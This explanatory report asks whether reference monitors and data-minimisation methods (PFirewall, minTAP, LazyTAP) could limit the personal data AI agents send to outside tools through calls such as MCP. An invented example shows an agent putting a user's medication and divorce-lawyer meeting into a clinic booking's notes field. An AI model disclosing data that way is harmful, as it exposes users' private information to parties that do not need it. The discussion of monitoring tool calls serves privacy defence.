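# Limiting what AI agents send to outside tools: does the reference-monitor method from smart homes transfer?

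## Reference monitors, data minimisation and tool calls

A reference monitor is a component of a computer system that allows, alters or blocks accesses to data or flows of data, all of which must pass through it. The idea comes from military computing in the early 1970s. Researchers have since placed such monitors between smart-home devices and the cloud services that run a household's automations, where they hold back readings that no automation uses. AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling outside software, such as a search engine or a clinic's booking system, and each call can send some of the user's data to whoever runs that software. Judging whether a monitor could limit that data in the same way requires a few concepts, most of which predate AI agents.

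### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer at the same time, but its existing systems could not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed checking every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions, such as read or write, in each cell. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the idea and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that implement it. Later writers mostly use "reference monitor" for both.

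Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can switch the security off. It must run at every reference, because any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny as the monitor. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) equates this last condition with being capable of proof.

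The HIS 635, a Honeywell machine of the time, failed these tests. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every reference. Even if the operating system is treated as the monitor, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The requirements are in tension here because a monitor that covers more of the system is harder to verify.

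In Anderson's design, an outside authority decides what each user may do, and the monitor enforces those permissions by allowing or refusing each request. Limiting personal data is harder because the monitor should often let a message through with part of it removed, and someone has to work out which part.

### Who may read, and how much a purpose needs

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which they offered more as warnings than as absolute rules. The principle of complete mediation repeats Anderson's requirement that nothing bypass the check, and extends it to start-up, recovery and maintenance. The principle of least privilege says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, a payroll program without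 access to medical files cannot leak them through a bug or malice.

Least privilege limits what a program can reach, but not what it does with the data it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder call the missing control "confinement", which their glossary defines as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. They also discuss controlling information after its release, as when a tax adviser needs a client's income figures but should not be able to pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Computer systems with such controls were rare in 1975, and the mechanisms were incomplete.

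The best-known definition of data minimisation is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 5(1)(c) requires the personal data that an organisation processes to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purposes. The preceding clause requires those purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate, so what is necessary can be judged against them. The organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it complies.

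Anderson's monitor controls who may read a piece of data, but a fully authorised recipient can still get more than a purpose needs. Minimisation limits the data to what that purpose requires. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, made every customer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" before buying. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), personalising commercial messages by title is not objectively indispensable to a transport contract, since the railway could address everyone in generic terms. Nor can the company rely on its legitimate interests if it did not tell customers of the interest when collecting the data, if the processing goes beyond what is strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweigh the interest.

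Nobody in that case disputed that SNCF Connect was the company the customers meant to deal with, so a list of authorised readers would not have blocked the data from reaching it. The dispute was about the purpose of collecting one field with two possible values, and it went through a regulator and two courts over more than three years.

### One tool call taken apart

An agent reaches outside software through a tool call, a structured request containing a tool name and arguments (named values). The usual format is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a shared standard for discovering and calling tools on other servers. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, and McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, describes it as the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion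 times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The application that runs the agent is the "host", and the outside program that offers tools is the "server". In MCP's architecture, the host enforces security policies and consent, so it is the obvious place for a monitor.

Each server publishes a schema for each of its tools, listing the arguments the tool accepts and their types. Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a weather tool with one required argument, a location, which the schema describes as "City name or zip code". The agent's call names the tool and sets the location to "New York". Because the argument's type is "string", the schema's check would pass any text, including a full street address or a sentence about why the user is travelling to New York.

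Take an invented case with more at stake. Ana types a request: book me a physiotherapy session on Tuesday afternoon, whenever I'm free. To act on it the agent assembles a context, meaning all the text in front of the language model when it composes the call. Here that is the request, Ana's stored profile, her calendar for Tuesday and the referral letter from her doctor. The calendar has a two o'clock meeting with a divorce lawyer. The letter mentions a torn knee cartilage and an antidepressant. The clinic's schema accepts a date, an earliest time, a name and a free-text field called "notes", which takes any wording. The agent fills them in:

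```
tool:           book_session
date:           2026-12-08
earliest_time:  15:00
name:           Ana Ruiz
notes:          Torn meniscus, right knee. Takes sertraline.
                Not free before three (seeing her divorce lawyer).
```

The recipient is whoever runs the booking server, and perhaps the clinic and other companies behind it.

The agent was entitled to read everything that went into this call. Strict least privilege might have kept it from reading Ana's other letters, but it needed her Tuesday calendar entries to find a free hour. The disclosure happened at a single step, when the agent reworded a calendar entry and put it into an argument sent to another company. Until then, the information about the lawyer had stayed inside Ana's own software. The agent needed to read about the meeting but not to tell the clinic about it, since the clinic needed only the hour. Fixing the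 agent's steps in advance does not solve this because, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*, even an agent with a fixed plan can disclose confidential information through tool arguments.

The schema is a poor guide to what data is necessary. It is the vendor's list of what the tool accepts, and the vendor can mark a field "required" even if the task doesn't need it, just as SNCF Connect's form required a title. Data can also leave outside the call's arguments. Under the 2026 specification, a server may answer a call with a request for more input. In Model Context Protocol's sample exchange, the weather server requests the user's GitHub username, and the client sends it in a separate part of a repeated call. A monitor that inspected only the arguments would miss it.

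The protocol's own safeguards depend on the user. Model Context Protocol advises client software to show users a tool's inputs before making the call, to avoid malicious or accidental leaks. It also requires hosts to get explicit consent before exposing user data to a server. If Ana looked at the notes field, she could delete half of it. But agreeing to let a clinic's server receive her data does not settle how much of it the booking needs.

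### Labels and contextual integrity

An information-flow label is a tag that travels with data and records who may receive them or how far to trust them. The idea is old: Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that gave each output file the highest classification found among its inputs. In the version for agents that Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture counts as untrusted. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read a document. If data *z* derive from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is the join of the other two, which for sets of readers means their intersection:

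ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*) = ℓ(*x*) ∩ ℓ(*y*)

If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. One policy that Kolluri and colleagues define, "permitted flow", lets a call send data out only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

Suppose Ana's calendar entry carries the label {Ana, lawyer} and the referral letter {Ana, doctor, clinic}. The note draws on both, so only Ana may read it, and a monitor that applied this policy alone would stop the call. It would also stop the "15:00", because the agent derived it from the calendar. Kolluri and colleagues describe the default rule as a conservative over-approximation, and the blocked time is an example of its drawback. The policy can also permit too much. The clinic may read the whole referral letter, so the policy would let the agent paste all of it into a request for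 a time slot.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, judges a disclosure by whether it fits the norms of its context, rather than by a fixed list of readers. Five parameters describe a disclosure: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. Changing any one of them can change whether the disclosure is appropriate. Ana's knee injury can be shared with a physiotherapist who will treat it, but sending the same fact to her employer may break the norms. Mentioning her divorce lawyer in a clinic booking would be inappropriate. Her antidepressant is a harder case, since a physiotherapist may well ask about medication, though perhaps not through the booking desk.

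### What the monitor must know

A reference monitor needs little judgement to filter data from a smart-home sensor, because the sensor sends known fields on a known schedule and the household's trigger-action rules show what the data are for. These rules are fixed automations of the form "when X happens, if Y holds, do Z". If the only rule is that motion in the hall after sunset turns on a lamp, the service running the rule needs the motion signal after sunset but not the temperature reading that the same sensor may send. PFirewall, a filter for smart-home device data, works in this setting, so its designers could settle in advance what each field means.

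An agent writes each message from scratch. Ana didn't mention a clinic's notes field in her request, and no existing rule lists the facts that a physiotherapy booking needs. The agent reworded her calendar entry before sending it, so a search for the original text would not find it.

A monitor for a smart-home device must determine which of a fixed set of fields a fixed rule uses. With an AI agent, the monitor must determine at every call what the request is for, which facts this recipient needs for that purpose, and whether the wording of the message reveals anything more. It is unclear whether a monitor that can do all this could be small enough to satisfy Anderson's third requirement.

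## Filtering device data before it reaches a smart-home platform

Chi, Zeng and colleagues built PFirewall, a filter for smart-home data, and tried it out in an office and three apartments (*PFIREWALL*, 2021).

The researchers first checked what a smart-home hub sends when no automation needs the data. They connected five devices, including a motion sensor, an arrival sensor and a smart outlet, to a hub from SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. They installed no automations, did not use the phone app and only handled the devices physically. Samsung's cloud still received motion, switch and temperature readings.

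According to Chi and colleagues, devices send everything to their hub because their makers don't know what the data will be used for, and because platforms offer services besides automation, such as a dashboard in the phone app. A household could choose whether to connect a device, but had almost no control over what it sent afterwards. *PFirewall* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, calls most of the data superfluous, meaning that it triggers no automation.

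The concern is that an intruder might later steal the data, curious staff might look through them, or the company might share them with partners such as advertisers. Chi and colleagues do assume that the platform runs its services faithfully and does not actively attack its users, and some of PFirewall's protection depends on this assumption.

### A mediator between the devices and the platform

A filter on the home router would not work, because the traffic between a commercial hub and its cloud is encrypted. Most platforms and devices are also closed products that outsiders cannot modify. PFirewall avoids both problems by connecting to the devices and the platform separately. The devices pair with it as they would with an ordinary hub, so it can inspect their readings. It then creates a virtual device for each real one and connects it to the platform in the normal way. The platform handles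 a virtual motion sensor like any other, but receives very little data from it.

The prototype runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with two plug-in radios for ZigBee and Z-Wave, the wireless standards that many home sensors use. WiFi devices are harder to handle because they usually send encrypted data straight to their manufacturer's cloud, and PFirewall has to fetch the readings from there through the manufacturer's programming interface. The manufacturer therefore still gets all the data, and the filter only limits what the automation platform gets.

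Chi and colleagues connected PFirewall to the older "classic" SmartThings, the newer SmartThings, and openHAB, an open-source system that runs on a gateway in the home. The newer SmartThings can request a device's current state. PFirewall responds with the last value it sent the platform, so these requests cannot bypass the filter.

### One rule, step by step

PFirewall derives its filtering policies from the household's own rules. The paper's worked example is a rule that turns on a fan when a presence sensor becomes "present", if the temperature is above 86°F. The presence sensor is a tag that someone carries.

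The resulting policy has two parts. The TRIGGER part names the event that starts it, and the CHECK part lists the other conditions that must hold. PFirewall also keeps two records, one of each device's actual state and one of the last value it reported to the platform. When a reading comes in, it goes through these steps:

1. If the reading is anything other than "present" from that sensor, send nothing.
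2. If the actual temperature is 86°F or lower, send nothing.
3. If the fan is already on, send nothing, since the rule would change nothing.
4. Otherwise, look up the last temperature reported to the platform. If it was above 86°F, leave it alone. If not, send a random value above 86°F in place of the real one.
5. Look up the last presence value reported. If it was "not present", send "present". If it was "present", send "not present" first and then "present" about 300 milliseconds later.

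The last step fixes a problem that the filtering creates. A presence sensor normally alternates between "present" and "not present", and the platform starts a rule only when the value changes. Because PFirewall withholds departures, the platform's recorded value may still be "present" from the previous arrival, and a second "present" would have no effect. The false "not present" resets the recorded value so that the next arrival counts as a change.

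Suppose that the last reported values were "not present" and 79°F, and that a resident called Ben carries the tag. An invented day might go like this:

| Time | At home | What the policy sends |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The empty apartment warms up to 88°F | Nothing |
| 17:30 | Ben arrives; it is 90°F and the fan is off | A random temperature above 86°F, then "present" |
| 19:00 | Ben switches the fan off and leaves | Nothing |
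| 21:00 | Ben comes back; it is 87°F | "Not present", then "present" |
| 23:00 | Ben goes out and returns; it is 80°F | Nothing |

By 23:00 the platform's temperature record is wrong, but the fan still works correctly because PFirewall checks the real temperature before it reports an arrival. In effect, PFirewall has already determined that the fan should come on when it sends the report.

Chi and colleagues say that in theory it could turn on the fan itself, and then no data would need to leave the home. They decided against this because households would lose the platform's other services, such as messaging and remote management, cutting out the platform might raise legal or ethical problems, and maintaining an equivalent rule engine would take a lot of work.

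Rules with delays need extra handling. For "when there has been no motion for five minutes, turn off the light", PFirewall runs the timer itself and reports "inactive" only when the time is up. The timer then has to be removed from the platform's copy of the rule, or the light would turn off after ten minutes instead of five. So PFirewall sometimes requires changes to the household's rules, though not to the platform's software.

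The random temperature is harmless for the fan rule but might not be for others. PFirewall's random range goes up to 10,000°F, the highest temperature SmartThings allows, so a value sent for the fan could set off an alert for temperatures above 100°F if the same household had one. Chi and colleagues describe a check for conflicts between users' policies and those derived from automations, but they do not describe one for conflicts among the derived policies. Their tests would not have exposed this problem because the 35 rules they used never set two different thresholds for one sensor.

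The method also depends on having the rules in a form PFirewall can use. For classic SmartThings, the researchers adapted an existing tool that extracts rules from an app's code. They entered the rules for the other two platforms by hand. The policy format cannot express some rules, such as one that turns on a sprinkler if less than 100 millimetres of rain has fallen in the past seven days. When a rule uses a device's past values like this, PFirewall lets all the values through.

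### Policies that users add

Some preferences cannot be inferred from automation rules. A household might want no data to leave the bedrooms at night, even if that stops a light from working. PFirewall's phone app has templates for such policies, which override the automatic ones.

When a user adds a policy, PFirewall looks for conflicts with the automations and warns the user about any it finds. Let T be a policy's trigger, C its other conditions and *a* one of its actions. Let S be the set of situations that satisfy a constraint, O the data that an action handles and E what the action does with them. Policies 1 and 2 conflict if all of the following hold:

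S(T₁) ∩ S(T₂) ≠ ∅

S(C₁) ∩ S(C₂) ≠ ∅

O(*a*₁) = O(*a*₂) and E(*a*₁) ≠ E(*a*₂) for some pair of actions

Two policies conflict when one event can start both, their conditions can hold at the same time, and they treat the same data differently. In the test office, one user policy blocked reports from a motion sensor between 5pm and 8am. An automation used the same sensor to turn on a heater when the temperature was below 70°F. If someone moved at 6pm while the temperature was below 70°F, one policy would block the reading and the other would send it. A constraint solver finds such conflicts in less than 0.4 seconds per pair of policies.

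Chi and colleagues also asked 20 students to try the templates. All found them easy or very easy and thought it useful to define their own policies, though two said they wouldn't spend time on it. Nineteen considered camera data sensitive, but fewer than three were concerned about any one of lights, heaters, humidity sensors or coffee makers. Yet a coffee maker's power use shows when someone is making coffee, and the researchers used that signal in their test attacks. People are unlikely to write policies for devices they think are harmless, which is a good argument for deriving most of the filtering from the rules.

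### Results in an office and three apartments

The researchers tested PFirewall in an office with five workers, an apartment with one resident and two apartments with two residents each. The participants wrote down the automations they wanted, and the researchers set them up and adjusted them for a week. The next week, PFirewall passed everything on unfiltered, and the events the researchers compared all matched. They then ran it for a week with filtering on.

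To check whether filtering had broken any automations, the researchers replayed the raw events from the filtered week to each platform, with PFirewall disconnected from the devices. This took another week because the events had to arrive at their original intervals. The commands each platform issued in the replay showed what should have happened, and they checked whether each one had a match within three seconds in the filtered week.

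In the filtered week the platforms issued 848 commands, of which 15 had no match in the replay. Participants had kept notes of when they operated devices from their phones, and after they corrected those notes, four commands remained unexplained. Chi and colleagues attributed these to phone operations that nobody remembered. One expected command, to turn off a light, never reached PFirewall. SmartThings' log showed that the platform had issued it, so it was probably lost on the way. Their explanation for the four commands is a guess, but even if it is wrong, filtering disrupted the automations very little.

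PFirewall reduced the number of events sent to the platforms by about 97%, and by over 99% for numeric readings such as temperature. Filtering added 0.49 to 0.69 seconds to each automation, which hardly matters for a heater but might be noticeable with a light.

The researchers also tried a simpler approach in one of the two-person apartments. For a week, PFirewall sent a device's real, unfiltered state only when the platform requested it. The coffee outlet, which ran on a fixed schedule, worked as usual, but none of the 95 commands expected from the other rules arrived. SmartThings requested a state only when somebody refreshed the phone app, so it could not detect that a door had just opened. Sending data only on request requires an automation service built for it, as in the later system LazyTAP.

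Chi and colleagues measured the gain in privacy by acting as an attacker who has the platform's data and knows which room each device is in. They wrote a rule for recognising each activity. For example, between one and ten minutes of motion in the bathroom counted as using the toilet, and motion in the bedroom followed by stillness everywhere counted as sleep. In one apartment, these rules detected 96% of the activities in the raw data and 19% in the filtered data. In another, the share fell from 100% to 13%. After filtering, the rules no longer detected any sleep in either apartment.

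These figures probably overstate the protection, because the researchers designed their recognition rules for a full stream of readings and used the same rules on both sets of data. A real attacker could adapt to the filtering. For example, the platform holds the automation rules, so its staff could work out that a motion report from a dark bathroom marks the start of a visit, and that the silence afterwards means only that the light is on. Chi and colleagues did not test this kind of inference. The sample was also small, at ten people over one week.

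### Where filtering saves little

The overall reduction of 97% is measured in events, so it mostly reflects the sensors that report most often. Results for single devices vary widely. The last column below gives the share of the time an attacker was right, after filtering, when they believed a device was active (motion detected, person present or light on).

| Device | Events before filtering | Events after | Correct share of guessed active time |
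|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor at a study desk | 5,046 | 2 | 31% |
| Bathroom motion sensor | 918 | 45 | 15% |
| Office motion sensor | 1,574 | 26 | 75% |
| Presence sensor, office worker 2 | 42 | 1 | 32% |
| Presence sensor, office worker 1 | 42 | 30 | 91% |
| Office light | 18 | 18 | 100% |

PFirewall removed 98% of the office motion sensor's events, but an attacker who concluded there was motion was still right three-quarters of the time, so a small number of well-timed events can reveal most of what the full set does.

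The two office workers generated the same number of presence events, but filtering removed only 29% of the first worker's. That worker had an extra automation that turned on the coffee machine on arrival in the morning, and another rule turned off the office light when everyone had left. Together, the two rules needed both the worker's arrivals and departures, so the platform received a nearly complete record of that person's working hours. The filter worked as intended, since it limits data to what the rules need. Similarly, a wardrobe light in one of the apartments came on when the door opened and went off when it closed, so the filter could not remove any door events.

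Filtering removed none of the office light's events. Chi and colleagues explain that two-valued readings are generally harder to withhold because rules often use them as triggers, but no rule in the office used this light as a trigger. A more likely reason is that the events confirmed the platform's own commands. The platform sent nine commands to turn the light on and nine to turn it off that week, which accounts for all 18 events. If so, the 0% is less bad than it looks, because the events gave the platform's operator no new information.

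### PFirewall as a reference monitor

PFirewall adds security to a finished system, an approach Anderson thought had little chance of working. It works reasonably well, largely because the platform does not try to defeat it. It falls short of the three requirements for a reference monitor, and those gaps would matter more if the platform did try.

PFirewall cannot fully meet the requirement that every flow pass through the monitor. Chi and colleagues looked at the 1,000 most-reviewed smart-home devices in five online stores and estimated that PFirewall could handle just over 74% of them. This includes WiFi devices that it could reach only through unofficial interfaces, which a manufacturer might close. If a household connects any of the remaining devices directly to the platform, their data reaches it unfiltered.

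PFirewall forwards all commands from the platform to the devices without checking them. Chi and colleagues argue that a hostile platform could not obtain more sensitive data, because PFirewall sends only the data that the user's rules need. However, that data depends partly on the state of devices that the platform controls. In the fan example, PFirewall reports an arrival only if the fan is off. On a hot day, a hostile platform could switch the fan off after each arrival to learn of the next one.

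PFirewall is only partly protected against tampering. It discards traffic from unknown sources, and its designers argue that it leaves a home no more exposed than any other hub would. However, the version for the newer SmartThings must accept connections from outside the home, and the study did not cover attacks over the home network. Because PFirewall's policies come from the automation rules, anyone who can add a rule can also make it release more data without touching the device. For example, an app that sent a notification for every movement in the hall would receive data on all of those movements. Chi and colleagues assume that some other tool has already removed malicious apps.

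PFirewall comes closest to a reference monitor in being small enough to verify. A policy can handle data in only eight ways, such as reporting a value, blocking it or replacing it with a random one, and the procedure for carrying out a policy takes about two dozen lines. The complete system is much larger because it includes the software for each type of device, the connections to each platform and the tool that extracts the rules. Nobody has proved any of it correct. The evidence is a few weeks of successful operation, and Anderson considered that kind of evidence weak. He wrote that a system's security is still unknown after a team of testers fails to break into it.

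The core is small because home automation rules are simple. Similarly, Anderson thought in 1972 that an existing computer could safely hold data at several levels of secrecy if its users could only query a database, but not if they could write their own programs.

### After the prototype

Few households seem to have anything like PFirewall. In *Synthesizing Smart Home Privacy Protection Mechanisms Across Academic Proposals and Commercial Documentations*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 117 research papers with the public documentation of 86 smart-home products. About 77% of the products relied on the cloud for processing, and 13% documented purely local processing. Manufacturers mostly offered ways to delete data they had already collected, and none of the more advanced academic proposals appeared in their documentation. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the devices themselves,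 so some manufacturers may filter data without documenting it. They also fault researchers for rarely testing their systems in real-world use and often ignoring costs. They list extra hardware, which PFirewall needs, as one of the obstacles.

PFirewall also depends on interfaces that the platform's owner can withdraw. The version for classic SmartThings, which ran at two of the four test sites, used small programs written in the Groovy language. Samsung announced in *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022) that SmartThings would stop supporting such programs from 30 September 2022 and process automations on the hub in the home. Local processing reduces the need to involve the cloud, but it does not determine what the hub sends there. Chi and colleagues had already counted the hub as part of the platform, because the company that runs the cloud also controls the hub.

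## Sending an automation service only what a rule uses

PFirewall filters readings from devices in one home, but many automations connect online accounts instead. Services called trigger-action platforms run these automations for users. The best known is IFTTT ("If This Then That"), and Zapier and Microsoft Power Automate work similarly. According to IFTTT (2026), AI assistants can now use MCP to reach more than 1,000 services through its platform.

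A rule on one of these platforms has a trigger, such as a new email, and an action, such as a post in a chat channel. The trigger service is where the event happens, and the action service carries out the action. Each trigger comes with several attributes, named pieces of data such as an email's sender, subject, body and time. A user can also add filter code, a short JavaScript program that runs between the trigger and the action and can change or skip the action.

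### Two kinds of excess access

Chen, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms*, give the example of a rule that posts the sender and subject of emails from a bank to the chat service Slack if they arrive between 9am and 5pm. The rule never uses the body of an email, and it uses nothing from emails that arrive at night. The email service still sends the automation service IFTTT every attribute of every email from the bank, because it has no information about what the rule does. Chen and colleagues call this attribute-level overprivilege.

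They call the other kind token-level overprivilege. When a user connects an account, the service gives IFTTT an access token, a credential for calling the service's programming interfaces (APIs) on the user's behalf. The token usually covers far more than any one rule needs, so that users have to log in only once per service. A dishonest platform, or anyone who stole the token for the bank rule, could use it to request emails from any sender at any time.

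This second problem persists. *Don't Bite Off More than You Can Chew* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to compare the permissions that 427 IFTTT services requested with the functions they offered. It found that 179 services (42%) requested at least one permission that none of their functions needed, often permission to manage, modify or delete something. The true share may be lower, because in a sample of 64 services that people labelled by hand, 17 (27%) had the problem.

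### Reading the need from the rule

Chen and colleagues built a system called minTAP to fix both problems on IFTTT. They observed that a program can use a rule's text and code to work out how much data the rule needs, without asking the user.

They assume that the platform may try to get more data, for example by altering a user's rules. They trust the user's own device and the trigger service, which already holds the data. They considered having the trigger service run the whole rule and send out only the result, but then an email provider would need to know the API of every chat service its users might connect.

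minTAP has two minimisers, programs that remove data before release without changing what the rule does. Chen and colleagues demonstrate them on a rule for new files in Google Drive, which amounts to this:

```
trigger:      new file (filename, upload time, path, content)
filter code:  if upload time is before 9am or after 5pm, skip
              if filename ends with .jpg, attach content
action:       send "New file named [filename] uploaded"
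```

The static minimiser sends every attribute that appears in the filter code or in the action's text. Here those are the upload time, the filename and the content, so it withholds only the path for every event. The dynamic minimiser runs a copy of the filter code on each new file and records which attributes the code reads. The table shows the results for a PDF uploaded at two different times, and for an invented photo.

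| File | Static minimiser releases | Dynamic minimiser releases |
|---|---|---|
| PDF at noon | Time, filename, content | Time, filename |
| Photo (.jpg) at 2pm | Time, filename, content | Time, filename, content |
| PDF at 4am | Time, filename, content | Nothing |

The static minimiser has to release the content every time because any file might be a photo, while the dynamic one releases it only when the file is a photo uploaded during working hours.

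Both minimisers run at the trigger service, but most of the preparation happens on the user's device. When the user creates a rule, a browser extension lists the attributes and makes the copy of the filter code. In the copy, it replaces the commands that set up the action with dummies, so that the copy reveals less to the trigger service about what the rule does. It signs the list and the copy, together with the rule's settings, and stores them on IFTTT as extra fields of the trigger. Each time IFTTT requests data, it passes these fields to the trigger service, which checks the signature, applies a minimiser and returns the reduced data. The dynamic minimiser must run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a malicious user could write filter code that attacks the service.

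The token gives IFTTT more access than the rule needs, and the signature stops IFTTT from using the excess. The trigger service rejects any request without a valid signature, so IFTTT cannot replace the bank's address with another one and collect the emails that match it. This works only if every rule that uses the service goes through minTAP. If a user has one ordinary rule on the same email account, a dishonest platform can use that rule to reach all the data in the account.

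### How much minTAP withholds

Chen and colleagues collected 59,009 public rules from IFTTT and analysed the 34,419 whose triggers involve private data, such as emails, documents or locations. minTAP would withhold a median of four attributes per rule, and at least two in over 90% of rules.

The paper's abstract calls these four attributes sensitive, but the count covers all unused attributes, including harmless ones. The researchers classified attributes by keywords in their names and rated about 61% of the unused ones highly sensitive. Another 27% were timestamps, which they rated low in sensitivity because a message's arrival time already shows the platform roughly when the event happened. Still, 79% of rules left at least one highly sensitive attribute unused.

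Only 376 of the rules, about 1%, had filter code. For the others, finding the necessary data meant checking which attribute names appeared in the action's text. The filter code was mostly a few lines long. In 315 of the 376 rules, it could skip the action. When it does, the dynamic minimiser withholds every attribute, a median of five, while the static one withholds a median of three. In 201 rules, the decision to skip depended only on the time. If events were spread evenly over the week, those rules would skip the action for 62% of them.

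The static minimiser added 0.45 milliseconds to each request and the dynamic one added 5.5 milliseconds. Users would not notice either delay, because an IFTTT rule takes more than two minutes on average from trigger to action. The load on the trigger service matters more. A small test server handled 2,462 requests a second with the static minimiser and 1,404 with the dynamic one. The researchers estimate that the most popular service on IFTTT gets about 1,892. They ran these tests on a trigger service they had built. Each real service would have to adopt minTAP, but IFTTT would not need to change anything.

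### A formal definition

minTAP either keeps or withholds a whole attribute. If a rule only checks whether an email's subject contains a certain word, the platform gets the entire subject whenever the rule goes ahead. The theory on which minTAP draws allows finer reductions. Antignac, Sands and Schneider (2016), in *Data Minimisation*, assume that the program receiving the data embodies the purpose of collecting them. A minimiser is then a second program that processes the data first.

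Let *p* be the receiving program and *x* any possible input. A function *m* that turns inputs into inputs is a minimiser for *p* if, for every *x*:

*p*(*m*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*)

*m*(*m*(*x*)) = *m*(*x*)

The first condition means that *p* gives the same result with the reduced data as with the original. The second means that applying *m* again removes nothing more.

A minimiser may merge two inputs, replacing both with the same value, if the program treats them alike. The set of all such pairs is the kernel of *p*:

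ker(*p*) = {(*u*, *v*) | *p*(*u*) = *p*(*v*)}

The kernel groups inputs that lead to the same output. A minimiser can pick one representative from each group and send it in place of any other member.

In the paper's example, a program decides whether employees qualify for a benefit by checking whether they earn less than $10,000. Salaries range from $0 to $100,000. The program has only two possible outputs, so the salaries fall into two groups, and the minimiser can send 0 for any salary below $10,000 and 10,000 for any other. For comparison, the last column of the table shows another minimiser that rounds each salary down to the nearest thousand.

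| Real salary | Qualifies? | Two representatives | Rounding down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | Yes | 0 | 7,000 |
| 8,400 | Yes | 0 | 8,000 |
| 9,999 | Yes | 0 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | No | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 45,250 | No | 10,000 | 45,000 |

For a salary of 8,400, the first minimiser sends 0. The program returns yes for both 0 and 8,400, and minimising 0 again gives 0, so both conditions hold. Rounding down also satisfies them, but it leaves 101 possible values instead of two and reveals much more about the salary. Even sending the real salary unchanged would satisfy them, so the definition guarantees that the program still works but not that the minimiser protects privacy.

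Antignac and colleagues define a best minimiser as one that discloses no more than any other minimiser for the same program. They prove that if data passes through a best minimiser, a recipient who secretly runs a second program on it learns nothing beyond what the legitimate output reveals. In the benefits example, the employer would learn only whether each person qualifies.

Every program has a best minimiser, but no procedure can always find it. Antignac and colleagues approximate it by exploring the program's possible paths and using a theorem prover to find inputs that lead to the same output. If the program has loops, a person may need to supply extra information about what each loop does. Chen and colleagues avoided this manual work by settling for whole attributes.

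Minimising is also harder when the data come from several sources. Suppose a program outputs 1 if at least one of two people reports a 1. A minimiser with access to both reports can replace (0, 1) and (1, 0) with (1, 1), which hides who reported what. If each person must minimise their own report without seeing the other's, neither can change anything, because either report could decide the result.

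### Fetching data only when the code reads them

IFTTT rules can also use data from several services, through queries that fetch what the trigger doesn't provide, such as a list of calendar events. According to IFTTT's *What is a Query*, queries run before the filter code, so the platform has the data before the code determines whether it needs them. minTAP's dynamic minimiser can't prevent this because the trigger service has no access to the calendar and so can't run the code in advance. The minimiser also fails if the code picks something at random, since the trial run and the real run may pick different items.

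Ahmadpanah, Hedin and Sabelfeld (2023), in *LazyTAP*, solve both problems by having the platform request each piece of data at the moment the running code reads it. One of their examples is a rule that runs every weekday morning and looks up the user's first important meeting. If the meeting is in the office, the rule posts its title and starting time to Slack. If not, it posts a fixed message. With LazyTAP, the rule runs as follows:

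1. The clock triggers the rule, and the platform starts the filter code without loading the calendar.
2. The code reads the first meeting's location. Only now does the platform send the query. The calendar service keeps the results and returns the location, with a token for requesting more.
3. If the location is not the office, the code posts the fixed message, and the platform fetches nothing else.
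4. If it is the office, the code reads the title and the starting time, and the platform fetches those two attributes.

The platform receives either one attribute or three. IFTTT would load every attribute of up to 50 events. If someone extended a static minimiser to cover queries, it would always release the location, title and starting time, because all three appear in the code.

Rule authors do not have to change their code, because LazyTAP gives it stand-in objects that behave like ordinary data. These objects fetch each value when the code first reads it, then store it for reuse. LazyTAP also delays filling in the action's default text, because doing so earlier could make the platform fetch data that the filter code makes unnecessary.

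Ahmadpanah and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of the language, that LazyTAP does not change what rules do. They call a LazyTAP state and an IFTTT state equivalent if fetching all the data missing from the LazyTAP state would make the two match. If a rule starts from equivalent states, it completes under LazyTAP exactly when it completes under IFTTT, and the final states are also equivalent.

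Another theorem, on precision, is that after a run the platform holds no more information under LazyTAP than under any correct method that reduces the data beforehand. The paper makes an exception for rules that have no queries and end up skipping their action. minTAP's dynamic minimiser sends nothing for these rules, but LazyTAP has already fetched whatever the code read to decide whether to act. The theorem also seems to hold only for methods that keep or drop whole attributes, as minTAP does. In the benefits example, a best minimiser would send 0 in place of a salary of $8,400, but LazyTAP would fetch the real figure because the code reads it.

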